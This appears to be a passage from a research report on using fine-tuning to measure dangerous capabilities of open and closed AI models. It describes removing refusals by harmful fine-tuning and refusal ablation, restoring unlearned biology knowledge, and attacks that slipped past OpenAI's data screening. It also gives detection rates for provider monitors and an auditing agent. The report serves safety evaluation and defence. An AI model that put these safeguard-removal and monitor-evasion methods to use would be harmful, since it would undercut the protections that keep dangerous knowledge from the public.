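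Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. An outsider who used hosted fine-tuning to remove a closed model's refusals and connected it to a search tool might therefore have got much of the same improvement. The model still fell short of experts at correcting protocols, although the team had built training data for that skill.

In hacking, the original gpt-oss never refused the test questions, so there were no refusals to remove. Domain training raised its score on the professional puzzles slightly, but within the margin of error. The browser hardly helped either, because the trained model didn't try to use it in 74 per cent of attempts and found something useful in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or giving up on promising approaches too early, which have little to do with computer security. Training on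 a stronger model's successful solutions did not fix these problems.

Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised by this result, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools and work through long tasks. If a closed model has had similar training, a customer using its fine-tuning API may lose little by being unable to add more. The result comes from one model, and it is weaker evidence about abilities that the developer didn't try to train.

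Overall, the trained versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold for biological and cyber risk. The team used a helpful-only version of o3 for the biology comparison. The order is uncertain on the test of practical know-how, because the paper puts the biology version one point ahead of o3, while the model card puts o3 first.

"Worst-case" in the paper's title is too strong. OpenAI writes in the model card that the hacking scores are probably lower bounds, and Wallace and colleagues list several ways their testing may have fallen short, including small training sets and simple tools. OpenAI also wanted to release the model, and half-hearted testing would have made the release look safer. It did ask for outside criticism from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who had worked with Zhan on the GPT-4 study. These reviewers made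 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

### How the gap grows with size

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how removing safeguards affects models of very different sizes. It defines a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capability between the released model and the same model with its safeguards removed.

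Measuring it directly would take a set of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, which they could not find and would not have wanted to publish. They used a substitute:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answered correctly on WMDP, a collection of harmless-looking multiple-choice questions that includes the chemistry set used by Bowen and colleagues. The researchers counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so refusals could not lower the score. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answered, as judged by StrongREJECT. There were 283 such requests for biology.

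The table shows their biology results for Llama-3 models before and after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Accuracy × compliance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
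| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

The gap between tuned and released scores tends to widen with model size, and for the largest model it is about twice that for the smallest. Fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy at any size, so the tuned models' scores rose with size because the larger models knew more and, once tuned, also complied more often. The 70-billion-parameter model is an exception to the widening gap only because its released version already answered 18 per cent of the dangerous requests. The other released models all score 0.03 or below, so an evaluator who tested only those would see almost no sign that the largest knew far more than the smallest.

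Results for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models mostly agree. The smallest, with half a billion weights, is an exception. It already complied with 74 per cent of the requests, and fine-tuning lowered both its compliance and its accuracy, giving a gap of about −0.15. The gap is about 0.4 at 7 billion weights and 0.6 at both 32 and 72 billion.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply two figures that both concern biological weapons but come from different questions. A model that does well on multiple-choice questions may do worse on open requests, which would make the product too high. The product is a reasonable index for comparing models, but it is not the share of dangerous questions a model would answer correctly. The two model families also had fairly ordinary safety training, and a model designed to resist fine-tuning might behave differently.

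### Predicting what prompts will find

For a closed model, most of the risk comes from people who can only send it prompts. Che and colleagues asked whether changing a model's internals can reveal weaknesses that such people might find later. They used eight unlearning methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology and saved eight versions from each. With one version published by other researchers, they had 65 models. They tried to recover the lost knowledge from each model with five prompting methods and six that changed the model itself, by fine-tuning it, disturbing its activations or deleting some of its weights.

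Prompting can be badly misleading about what a model still knows after unlearning. One model scored 70 per cent on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning with representation rerouting and 26 per cent afterwards, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The best prompting method raised this only to 28 per cent, so an evaluator who could only send prompts would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best method that used the model's internals raised the score to 66 per cent.

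Recovery could also be very quick. In six of the eight best unlearned models, a single training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 points. The passages can't have taught the model much of what the test covers, so the result supports using harmless material from the same field when a provider won't accept anything else. But unlearned models may be easier to restore this way than a model with a narrow lock like Oak's.

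The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompting method on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private prompting method whose details most of the team didn't know, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60. So on these models, the score after fine-tuning usually didn't underestimate what prompts could achieve.

Predicting exactly how well the prompts would do was harder. The researchers estimated the success of the best prompting method from the results of other methods. With four predictors, the correlation between estimated and actual success was 0.77 using prompting results alone and 0.83 when they could include results from methods that work on the model's internals. The share of variation explained (the square of the correlation) therefore rose from about 59 to 69 per cent, which is useful but not large. Deleting weights and fine-tuning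 on harmless text both tracked the private method's success, but a customer using a hosted API can only do the fine-tuning.

The 65 models provide less evidence than 65 independent ones would, because they all come from the same base model and 64 of them come from eight training runs. The researchers also tested nine models tuned to refuse or comply with harmful requests, which are closer to commercial chat models. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but there was no clear correlation between the results of the two methods. Recovery on WMDP was also a poor predictor of scores on the institute's own biology test. The results of tampering with a model seem to predict how well other attacks will do on the same test better than they predict how the model will do on a different test.

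### What a hosted customer goes without

With a hosted service, the customer has to use the provider's training methods. Wallace and colleagues, who had the weights, could design their own rewards and train gpt-oss while it worked with a browser or a command line. An evaluator without that freedom may wrongly conclude that a model can't do a task, when it has only had too little practice with the tools.

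Results also depend on the fine-tuning settings. The result of 64 out of 65 in Che and colleagues' study depends on taking the better of full fine-tuning and LoRA, a choice the provider normally makes for its customers. Dombrowski and colleagues built an automatic search for settings into their toolkit because small differences in settings had defeated safeguards meant to resist fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026) combines many such attacks in one test suite and measures both how harmful a model becomes and how much general ability it keeps. A hosted customer who tries one method with one set of settings and fails learns little about whether other methods or settings would work.

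The length of training can make a test understate or overstate a model's abilities. A small job may miss an ability that takes a lot of data to bring out, like some of those Vergara-Browne and colleagues studied. Someone with the weights can also continue pretraining the model on very large collections of documents. Wallace and colleagues think that restoring the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of gpt-oss's training data might have raised its scores further. However, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been filtered this way, so a modest amount of extra pretraining data might not add much. If training goes on long enough to teach the model the subject, the final score overstates the model's original knowledge.

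A view of the model's activations can give an evaluator a cleaner way to remove refusals. Refusal ablation compares the activations for harmful and harmless prompts, finds a pattern associated with refusing, and edits the weights to suppress it, without any training. Dombrowski and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples:

| Llama-3.3-70B | Compliance on biology requests | Quality of answers to harmless trivia |
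|---|---|---|
| As released | 18% | 97% |
| Fine-tuned | 78% | 84% |
| Refusal ablation | 99% | 98% |

Accuracy on the biology questions was 82 per cent in all three cases. An evaluator who could only fine-tune this model would still face refusals on about a fifth of the requests. The answers it did give would probably also be worse than the model's best, and multiple-choice scores would not have shown the loss. Smaller Llama models lost more quality. Even with access to the weights, ablation does not always work. It failed on the smallest Qwen model, and the team could not produce a good ablated version of the largest Llama.

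Seeing the activations doesn't guarantee the right answer, as investigators found in the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' game. Gradients are more practically useful because they can steer an automatic search for prompts. Without them, the search is weaker and may miss a prompt that works.

With the weights, an evaluator can save the model after every training step and test each version. This matters because even a couple of steps can greatly raise or lower a model's score, as they did in Finke and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI's service keeps only the versions from the last three passes through the training data, so the best one may be lost, which would make the estimate too low. The customer also can't see how quickly the score rose, which is a clue to whether training revealed the ability or taught it. Running several jobs of different lengths would show part of how the score changed,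 at extra cost.

If an evaluator has many saved versions of a model and picks the one that scores highest on the test, luck will make that score too high. Wallace and colleagues avoided this in their hacking experiments by using one set of puzzles to decide when to stop training and another for the final score.

An evaluator who has the weights can run the model without the provider's filters or request limits. In a commercial service, a separate filter may block a request or a reply even after the customer has trained the model not to refuse. If the evaluator counts blocked replies as wrong answers, the test will underestimate what the model knows. Charnock and colleagues warn that such safeguards can hide the full extent of a model's abilities, and that limits on the number of requests can leave an evaluator with too few results to be statistically useful. The filters do protect the public,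 however, so a score obtained without them overstates what an ordinary user could get from the product.

A downloaded model also stays the same. If a provider updates or withdraws a closed model, other researchers can't repeat an old experiment, and a difference in scores between two studies could come from the model, the judge or the training. This leaves mistakes uncorrected, though it doesn't bias estimates in either direction. Charnock and colleagues add that lasting access to the same model makes it harder for a developer to report only its best results. Che and colleagues published 64 of their unlearned models, so anyone with a better method can try it on the same weights.

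Access to the weights also lets an evaluator keep its test questions private. A customer of a hosted service has to send them to the provider and cannot check what happens to them afterwards. If they end up in the training data of a later model, that model's score will be too high. Public questions can have the same problem. Wallace and colleagues included WMDP's biology and chemistry sets in their training data, so those questions can no longer measure what their biology version knows. Experts wrote the unpublished protocols in the table above partly to avoid this problem. A government laboratory might also be willing to put its most sensitive questions to a model on its own computers but not to a company's service. If it leaves those questions out, the test will not measure the abilities that worry it most.

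### What open weights cannot offer

These advantages apply only to models whose weights the evaluator has. Experiments on an open model give indirect evidence of what a particular closed model can do. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with its own best methods and more freedom than any hosted customer has, yet the resulting model was on average less capable than o3, a closed model the company had released four months earlier. Anyone who used gpt-oss as a stand-in for o3 would have underestimated o3.

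Open models have stayed fairly close behind since then. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into a single index, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That lag corresponds to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

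Open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking than they do on average across all subjects, and the hacking lag matters more here. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported in October 2026 that the best open model on its index of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, compared them with private benchmarks and found that they understated it by almost a factor of two, though the post describes its data as imperfect.

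Open models' lag of a few months can matter a great deal if a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model. Fine-tuning that closed model, even through a restricted service, could reveal something that work on an open model would not. But this advantage exists only if the provider offers fine-tuning for its strongest models. GPT-4o, which Betley and colleagues tuned through OpenAI's service, scores about 129 on Epoch AI's index, below the open models gpt-oss-120b (about 141) and Kimi K2.6 (about 152), the latter from April 2026.

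## How providers screen fine-tuning data and tuned models

A company that sells fine-tuning of a strong closed model still decides which jobs run and which tuned models the customer can use. It can check the uploaded data, add safety examples during training, test the tuned model before releasing it, verify customers' identities, and monitor how they use the model. These measures are meant to prevent misuse, but they also affect what an evaluator can find out.

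### What OpenAI and Microsoft document

When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it said that it screened training data with its general moderation tool and a second system that used GPT-4 (*GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*). OpenAI's current guide to supervised fine-tuning doesn't mention this screening and focuses on the test that follows training.

For that test, OpenAI sets a pass threshold in each of its 13 safety categories. If too many of a tuned model's answers fail in one category, the company blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the same test and rule for models trained on a grader's scores. Most of the categories are familiar from content moderation, such as hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. None is specific to weapons or cyberattacks, and the nearest is "illicit",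 which covers advice on committing illicit acts, such as shoplifting. The guide gives neither the thresholds nor the number of test questions, so an outsider can't infer from a pass how often the tuned model would answer a dangerous request.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and runs its own checks. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models Azure customers could tune, describes two automatic checks. Before training, Azure scans the data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness, and the job fails if any of it exceeds a set severity. After training, Azure simulates a conversation with the tuned model and checks the replies for the same four kinds of content. If it finds too much, the customer can't deploy the model. Customers can't change the thresholds, and they don't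 pay for a job that fails either check.

The table sets out what these documents cover.

| Point of control | OpenAI | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded data | Moderation tool and a GPT-4 system (2023 announcement); not in the current guide | Four categories; the job fails above a set severity |
| Safety examples added in training | Not described | Not described |
| Test of the tuned model | 13 categories, each with a pass threshold | Simulated conversation; four categories |
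| Monitoring in use | Not described in the guides | Mentions content filters, which customers can configure separately |
| Customer verification | Not described in the guides | Not described |

A company may well run checks that its fine-tuning guides don't describe. For example, it might verify customers when they open an account, or keep a safeguard secret so that attackers can't prepare for it. Google has also offered fine-tuning of its Gemini models, and Amazon has offered it for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Their checks may differ from OpenAI's and Microsoft's, so the measurements below, nearly all from OpenAI's service, may not apply to them.

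### How well data screening works

Qi and colleagues ran several moderation tools on the 100 harmful examples they had used to tune GPT-3.5. The tools included Perspective, which is Google's toxicity scorer, and Detoxify, which is an openly available one.

| Check | Requests flagged | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 17% | 21% |
| Perspective | 4% | 17% |
| Detoxify | 6% | 27% |

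Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each request together with its answer, and it gave all 100 pairs the highest harm score. OpenAI's screening at the time also included a GPT-4 system, but it flagged none of them. Qi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had set its system to be much more cautious about flagging. If so, the problem was more in the settings or instructions than in GPT-4's ability to recognise harmful data. The researchers didn't report how often their own judge would flag an ordinary customer's data, which a provider would need to know before relying on the judge.

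A tool that flags only 17 per cent of the requests in Qi and colleagues' harmful set might still be useful, because a provider can reject a whole file over a few bad lines. But ordinary data contains flagged lines too. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran a newer version of OpenAI's tool on HelpSteer, a public collection of requests and helpful answers. It flagged 10.75 per cent of the examples, including a plain reflection on what death is. A rule that rejected any file with more than a tenth of its lines flagged would have rejected both the harmful set and HelpSteer. The two measurements come from different versions of the tool, so the exact gap between them means little.

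OpenAI's screening soon became stricter, at least for its best model. When Pelrine and colleagues submitted openly harmful sets of 10 and 100 examples later in 2023, the GPT-4 service rejected both, while the GPT-3.5 service accepted them. The GPT-4 service also blocked two datasets with which another group had trained GPT-3.5 to reveal private email addresses. It blocked the 340 examples that Zhan and colleagues had used too, so the best-known demonstration on GPT-4 had stopped working within months. Pelrine and colleagues add that the filter did not prevent most of their own attempts. Ordinary data passed the filter because it contained no harmful content to detect, even when training on it weakened the model's refusals.

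Some customers have complained that screening is too strict. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, a post on a Microsoft help forum, Cohen (2024) said that Azure had rejected his training data for violence, although OpenAI's moderation tool had passed it. In *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user working in healthcare described the same mismatch for lines that included names and search results. Nobody has verified either account, and two complaints can't show how often this happens. But they suggest that a fine-tuning service's screening can be stricter than the public tool, whereas Qi and colleagues had found it looser. Tests of the public tool are therefore a poor guide to what a provider will accept.

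Data screening also requires the provider to inspect material that its customers may consider private. Qi and colleagues raise this as a privacy and intellectual property concern. Microsoft partly addresses it by running its checks in a workspace reserved for the customer and keeping only the decision on whether the model may be deployed.

### Adding safety examples to the training

Instead of rejecting suspicious data, a provider could try to counteract it by mixing its own examples of the model refusing harmful requests into every job. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 with three kinds of training data. Each cell in the table gives the number of safety examples added and the resulting harmfulness rate.

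| Customer's data | No safety examples | Fewest added | More added | Most added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 10: 72.1% | 50: 26.4% | 100: 23.0% |
| 10 examples with nothing openly harmful | 87.3% | 3: 43.3% | 5: 40.0% | 10: 13.0% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 31.8% | 250: 21.8% | 500: 19.7% | 1,000: 22.1% |

The method helped in every case, including the one where a content screen would have flagged nothing. It never returned the model to its original rate, which was 1.8 per cent for the harmful examples. The benefit also levelled off. Doubling the safety examples from 50 to 100 lowered the rate by only another 3.4 points, and 1,000 examples did no better than 500 with the Alpaca data. Qi and colleagues had expected the shortfall, because OpenAI's original safety training used human feedback, while theirs only gave the model refusals to imitate.

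They did not test whether the added refusals make the model worse for honest customers. A model trained on hundreds of refusals might decline harmless requests or do the customer's task less well. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft says in its fine-tuning guides that it adds such examples. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether either company does, since a customer sees only the file it uploaded and the model it gets back.

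### GPT-4o-mini became safer after ordinary tuning

In one experiment, something does seem to have happened in between. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* is mainly a study of Llama and Mistral models, but in June 2025 the researchers also tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. They used Dolly and an equal-sized subset of Alpaca, 14,624 examples each, and made five passes through the data. They then gave the tuned models 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test, and counted how many the models fulfilled.

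After tuning on the same data, the open-weight models fulfilled substantially more of these requests, while GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer. The researchers repeated the Alpaca job with five random seeds, and the tuned copies were again safer than the original on average, though the results varied a good deal between measurements.

A log from one of the jobs shows that training took about 42 minutes and that OpenAI then spent 13 minutes checking the new model against its usage policies before enabling it. The researchers infer that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service that acted either during training or when the model was answering. The check in the log can't fully explain the result, because a test that only passes or blocks a finished model doesn't make it refuse more often, and the researchers mention no blocked models. Either safety examples added to the training data or a filter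 on the tuned model's replies would account for the result.

OpenAI may also have done nothing unusual, and GPT-4o-mini's refusals may simply survive fine-tuning better than those of small open-weight models. Pelrine and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-4 on a thousand Alpaca examples left its refusals of plain requests intact, though durable refusals wouldn't explain why a model would become safer. The researchers call OpenAI's apparent safeguards appropriate and responsible, but say that the safeguards obscure research conclusions and that they can't say much about how fine-tuning alone affects this model.

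When the tuned copies did comply with a request for hate speech, some of their replies were more toxic than any the researchers had seen from the original model. A provider that tested only how often a model refuses would miss this.

### Monitoring and verifying customers

Partway through the same study, OpenAI warned the researchers by email that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, which its terms forbid. One of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, which asks for text promoting political beliefs, almost certainly triggered the flag. The researchers couldn't resolve the issue before their deadline, so they dropped the 10 questions in that category and used the remaining 430.

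The email shows that OpenAI was monitoring the use of its models, but one case is not enough to estimate how much misuse the company catches. The case also shows how hard it is to infer a customer's purpose from monitoring. The team worked for Canada's National Research Council on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, but it received the kind of warning that a political campaign would have received.

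Of the measures listed, only customer verification could in principle distinguish an evaluator from a misuser. Both may upload the same file and ask the tuned model the same questions, but they differ in who they are and what they will do with the answers. OpenAI no longer admits new users to its fine-tuning platform, which reduces the number of unfamiliar customers it has to assess, but the OpenAI guide doesn't mention checking the identity or purpose of those who remain.

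### An auditor that reads the data and questions the model

Testing a tuned model with a fixed set of questions can miss harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues produced a copy of GPT-3.5 whose harmfulness rate was 4.2 per cent on their standard test but 63.3 per cent in circumstances the test did not cover. The provider has an advantage over an ordinary tester because it also holds the training file.

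Egler and colleagues built an automated auditor to exploit this advantage, using the language model Claude Sonnet 4 and a set of tools. The auditor can read the training examples or have another model summarise all of them, and it can question the model before and after tuning. It can also run Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful requests, adapt them to possible harms it finds in the data, and write and run short programs. Once it has enough evidence, it gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider blocks jobs that score above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but lets more harmful jobs through.

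Egler and colleagues tested the auditor on 13 tuned models made through OpenAI's service. Five were tuned on legitimate data, such as Alpaca and a set of questions about proteins and disease. The other eight reproduced attacks from earlier research, and the team reported that all eight had got past OpenAI's existing defences. They audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, so each set was used in 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of legitimate ones. The table shows the share of harmful models' audits that the auditor flagged when the threshold allowed a given rate of false alarms.

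| What the auditor could do | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Run the 330 standard requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, and adapt the 330 requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Use every tool | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

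The first two rows matter more for judging current practice than the headline result of 56.2 per cent in the last row, because they come closest to what OpenAI and Microsoft describe doing after training. When the auditor could not see the training data, it found at most a fifth of the harmful jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It learned what to look for by reading the data, and its results improved most when it could adapt the test to what it had read.

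Giving the auditor every tool lowered detection to 6.2 per cent when no false alarms were allowed, because a more capable auditor also found more to worry about in legitimate models. The team avoided this by having one auditor review the reports of ten others and investigate further, using only the training data and questions to both models. This auditor flagged 49.4 per cent of harmful audits with no false alarms, compared with 5.6 per cent for a single auditor with the same tools.

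Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. The model tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very coherently, and tuning on Alpaca is known to weaken refusals. The experiment used "legitimate" to describe the customer's purpose, but the auditor scored how dangerous the tuned model was. A provider has to decide which of the two to police. If it blocks every model whose refusals have weakened, it will turn away many customers who did nothing wrong.

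The detection rate is specific to these eight attacks. Egler and colleagues chose attacks that are hard to spot, so the auditor might do much better on crude ones. It might also miss new kinds of attack more often. The false-alarm rate is even less certain. It is based on one false alarm in 100 audits, which covered only five models. Even if each audit had covered a different customer's model, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5 per cent.

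An audit with the data and questions alone cost about $1, under 1 per cent of the average tuning job's $120 cost, but caught only 20.3 per cent of the harmful audits at the 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The better versions cost more, and the arrangement with ten preliminary audits would presumably cost at least ten times as much. The researchers don't consider the auditor ready for commercial use, because an attacker would still get through about half the time. They couldn't use Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, as the auditor because its safeguards made it refuse to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear material.

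### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can produce more false alarms than correct detections, because nearly all fine-tuning jobs are presumably honest. If a provider runs 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious, a check that catches 90 per cent of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag 90 malicious jobs and 999 honest ones.

| | Malicious jobs | Honest jobs | Total |
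|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right, or about 8 per cent. In general, if a share π of jobs is malicious and the check has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f,

share of flags that are right = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

The figures are invented, and no provider in this account publishes the number of malicious jobs it receives. The result doesn't depend much on the detection rate. If that rate were Egler and colleagues' 56.2 per cent instead of 90, about 5 per cent of flags would be right. Perfect detection would raise the share only to 9 per cent. To make half the flags right at a detection rate of 90 per cent, the provider would have to cut false alarms to about 0.09 per cent of legitimate jobs, or one in 1,100, which is too low a rate to confirm by testing five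 legitimate models.

A provider can make its flags more accurate by checking flagged jobs a second time. If a second check with the same error rates examined the 1,089 flagged jobs, it would flag 81 of the malicious ones, miss the other 9, and flag about 10 of the honest ones, so 89 per cent of the final flags would be right. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice, if one check wrongly flags a medical dataset, the other is likely to do the same.

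A screen strict enough to catch most misuse could turn away ten honest customers for every misuser. This gives providers a reason to set automatic screens leniently, as Qi and colleagues suspected OpenAI had done in 2023.

### What screening does to a capability estimate

A provider may reject the training file when an evaluator wants to test a model on weapons questions. It would be a mistake to record this as a failed attempt to elicit the capability, because the model never trained on the data and the rejection provides no evidence about its ability. If the evaluator removes any content the screen might flag and a second job runs, the tuned model's score reflects what the provider allowed as well as what the model can do.

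If the provider accepts the file but blocks the tuned model, the evaluator learns slightly more. The block means that the tuned model gave too many unacceptable answers in at least one category, so the training probably made it more willing to comply, unless the original model was already close to the threshold. The evaluator can't grade those answers, so their quality remains unknown.

Blocking also distorts the results that remain. Suppose an evaluator runs three fine-tuning jobs and plans to give the tuned copies the same invented test of 200 questions. The copies would answer 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the questions, and each would get 60 per cent of its answers right. With refusals counted as wrong, they would score 18, 36 and 54 per cent. If the provider blocks the two most compliant copies, the evaluator's best score falls from 54 per cent to 18. That score is still a valid lower bound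 on what the model can do, but a much less informative one.

Hidden safety training is worse for an evaluator than a rejection or a block, because the job appears to succeed. Suppose the provider mixes refusals into the training, and the tuned copy answers only 50 of the 200 questions and gets 30 right. Its score is 15 per cent, but it could have scored anywhere from 15 to 90 per cent if it had answered everything. An evaluator who saw only the 15 per cent, and believed that the tuning had removed the refusals, could badly underestimate the model.

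Reporting refusals separately prevents the worst of this error. If the model answers 50 questions and gets 30 right, its score is still 60 per cent, though that figure is less certain because the sample is smaller and probably milder. It also helps to run a control job, which tunes a copy of the model on ordinary data. If that copy refuses more than the original, as happened with GPT-4o-mini, the evaluator has reason to suspect the provider is adding something, and should trust a low score on the real job even less.

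Filters on replies lower a score, but monitoring can raise it if a warning leads the evaluator to drop the most sensitive questions, as the Canadian team had to do with one category. The score on the remaining questions may be higher than it would have been on the full test, and it no longer measures the abilities that prompted the test.

Providers have a reason to screen despite these drawbacks. A tuned copy that answers an evaluator's questions about nerve agents would answer anyone else's, and the provider sees the same upload whether the customer is an evaluator or someone planning misuse. Qi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Keeping weights secret would do little to prevent misuse if any customer could train the refusals away.

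Better detection won't ease the conflict between screening and evaluation. It might stop screens from wrongly flagging a cookery dataset, but a screen that flags an evaluator's file of harmful requests with compliant answers is working properly, and more accurate screens will block such tests more reliably. Loosening the screens for every customer would be a poor solution, since evaluators are few and the provider could make separate arrangements with them, as OpenAI did with Zhan and colleagues.

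Publishing exact screening thresholds would help attackers tune their data to pass. Providers have less reason to withhold whether they add safety examples to a fine-tuning job or filter the tuned model's replies. Disclosing this would help attackers much less, and it would let an evaluator tell whether a refusal came from the model, the customer's training or something the provider added.

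## Which closed models can still be tuned, and what evaluators get instead

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI told customers that it was closing its fine-tuning service. Organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one from that day. On 2 July OpenAI stopped accepting jobs from organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers can submit jobs until 6 January 2027.

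The July step probably affected academics most, because a research group usually tunes a few copies for a paper, tests them and moves on, while a business that has built a product on a tuned model uses it every day. A group that finished its experiments in April would have lost access in July, even if it had been a customer since 2023.

Sources disagree about the final date. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a developers' guide from the start of December, gives 15 December for new self-serve jobs, with the note "restricted access". OpenAI's own timetable, last checked in August, gave 6 January. OpenAI may have added another restriction since then, or TecAdmin may be wrong. Anyone with a job still to run would be wise to treat 15 December as the deadline.

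### The tuned copies are going too

Customers can keep using a tuned copy of an OpenAI model until the base model shuts down. OpenAI says they can use it until the base model is deprecated, but Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) points out that this wording is misleading. OpenAI's own glossary defines a model as deprecated from the day the company announces its retirement, yet tuned copies kept working for months after such announcements.

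| Base model | Shutdown date, including tuned copies |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o (later versions), GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 |

The October shutdown seems to have gone ahead. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported four days later that OpenAI had withdrawn versions of GPT-4 and o1, and TecAdmin lists o4-mini as gone. Neither mentions the tuned copies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the evidence that those were shut down is OpenAI's schedule, which gave them the same date.

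OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). That is three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy is to give at least six for generally available models. If the service stays open until 6 January, a customer who runs a fine-tuning job on the last day could use the resulting model for about eight days.

Few models were left to tune even before that. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* (2026), a forum thread from May, one user wrote that customers could tune only the GPT-4.1 models on example answers and only o4-mini with a grader, which is called reinforcement fine-tuning. If so, reinforcement fine-tuning ended in practice when o4-mini shut down in October, and active customers can now tune only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

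GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. In April 2026, before OpenAI announced the closure, its public documentation listed no GPT-5 model as tunable, although GPT-5 had been on sale for eight months. However, TecAdmin says that tuned versions of GPT-5 and o3 will shut down with their base models on 11 December. Some customers may have had private access to tuning for these models, or OpenAI may have used its standard wording.

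OpenAI's fine-tuning service had stopped offering the company's strongest models well before it began to close. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so an evaluator who wanted to fine-tune a capable model to test for dangerous capabilities could usually do better by downloading one.

### Other companies' services

OpenAI's dates apply to its own developer platform and don't determine what Microsoft will do on Azure. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still gave GPT-4o on Azure as an example of a tunable model. Google's tuning service for Gemini models and Amazon's for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, are also separate from OpenAI's platform.

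The evidence for these services is too old to show what is on sale in December 2026. Another weakness, shared with OpenAI's service, is that the company chooses which models customers can tune. An evaluator who wants to know what a new Claude or Gemini model can do learns little from tuning an old one.

### Repeating the 2023 studies

The closures have made the best-known experiments on closed models almost impossible to repeat exactly. OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023 with gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. It retired that version on 13 September 2024 and stopped allowing new tuned copies of it, though existing copies kept working. Researchers could still repeat the method on a later GPT-3.5, but not on the original model. If the October shutdown went as scheduled, the later GPT-3.5 and any surviving tuned copies from 2023 are gone too.

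OpenAI says developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. It gives no price, and the arrangement seems better suited to a large business than to a university group checking an old result.

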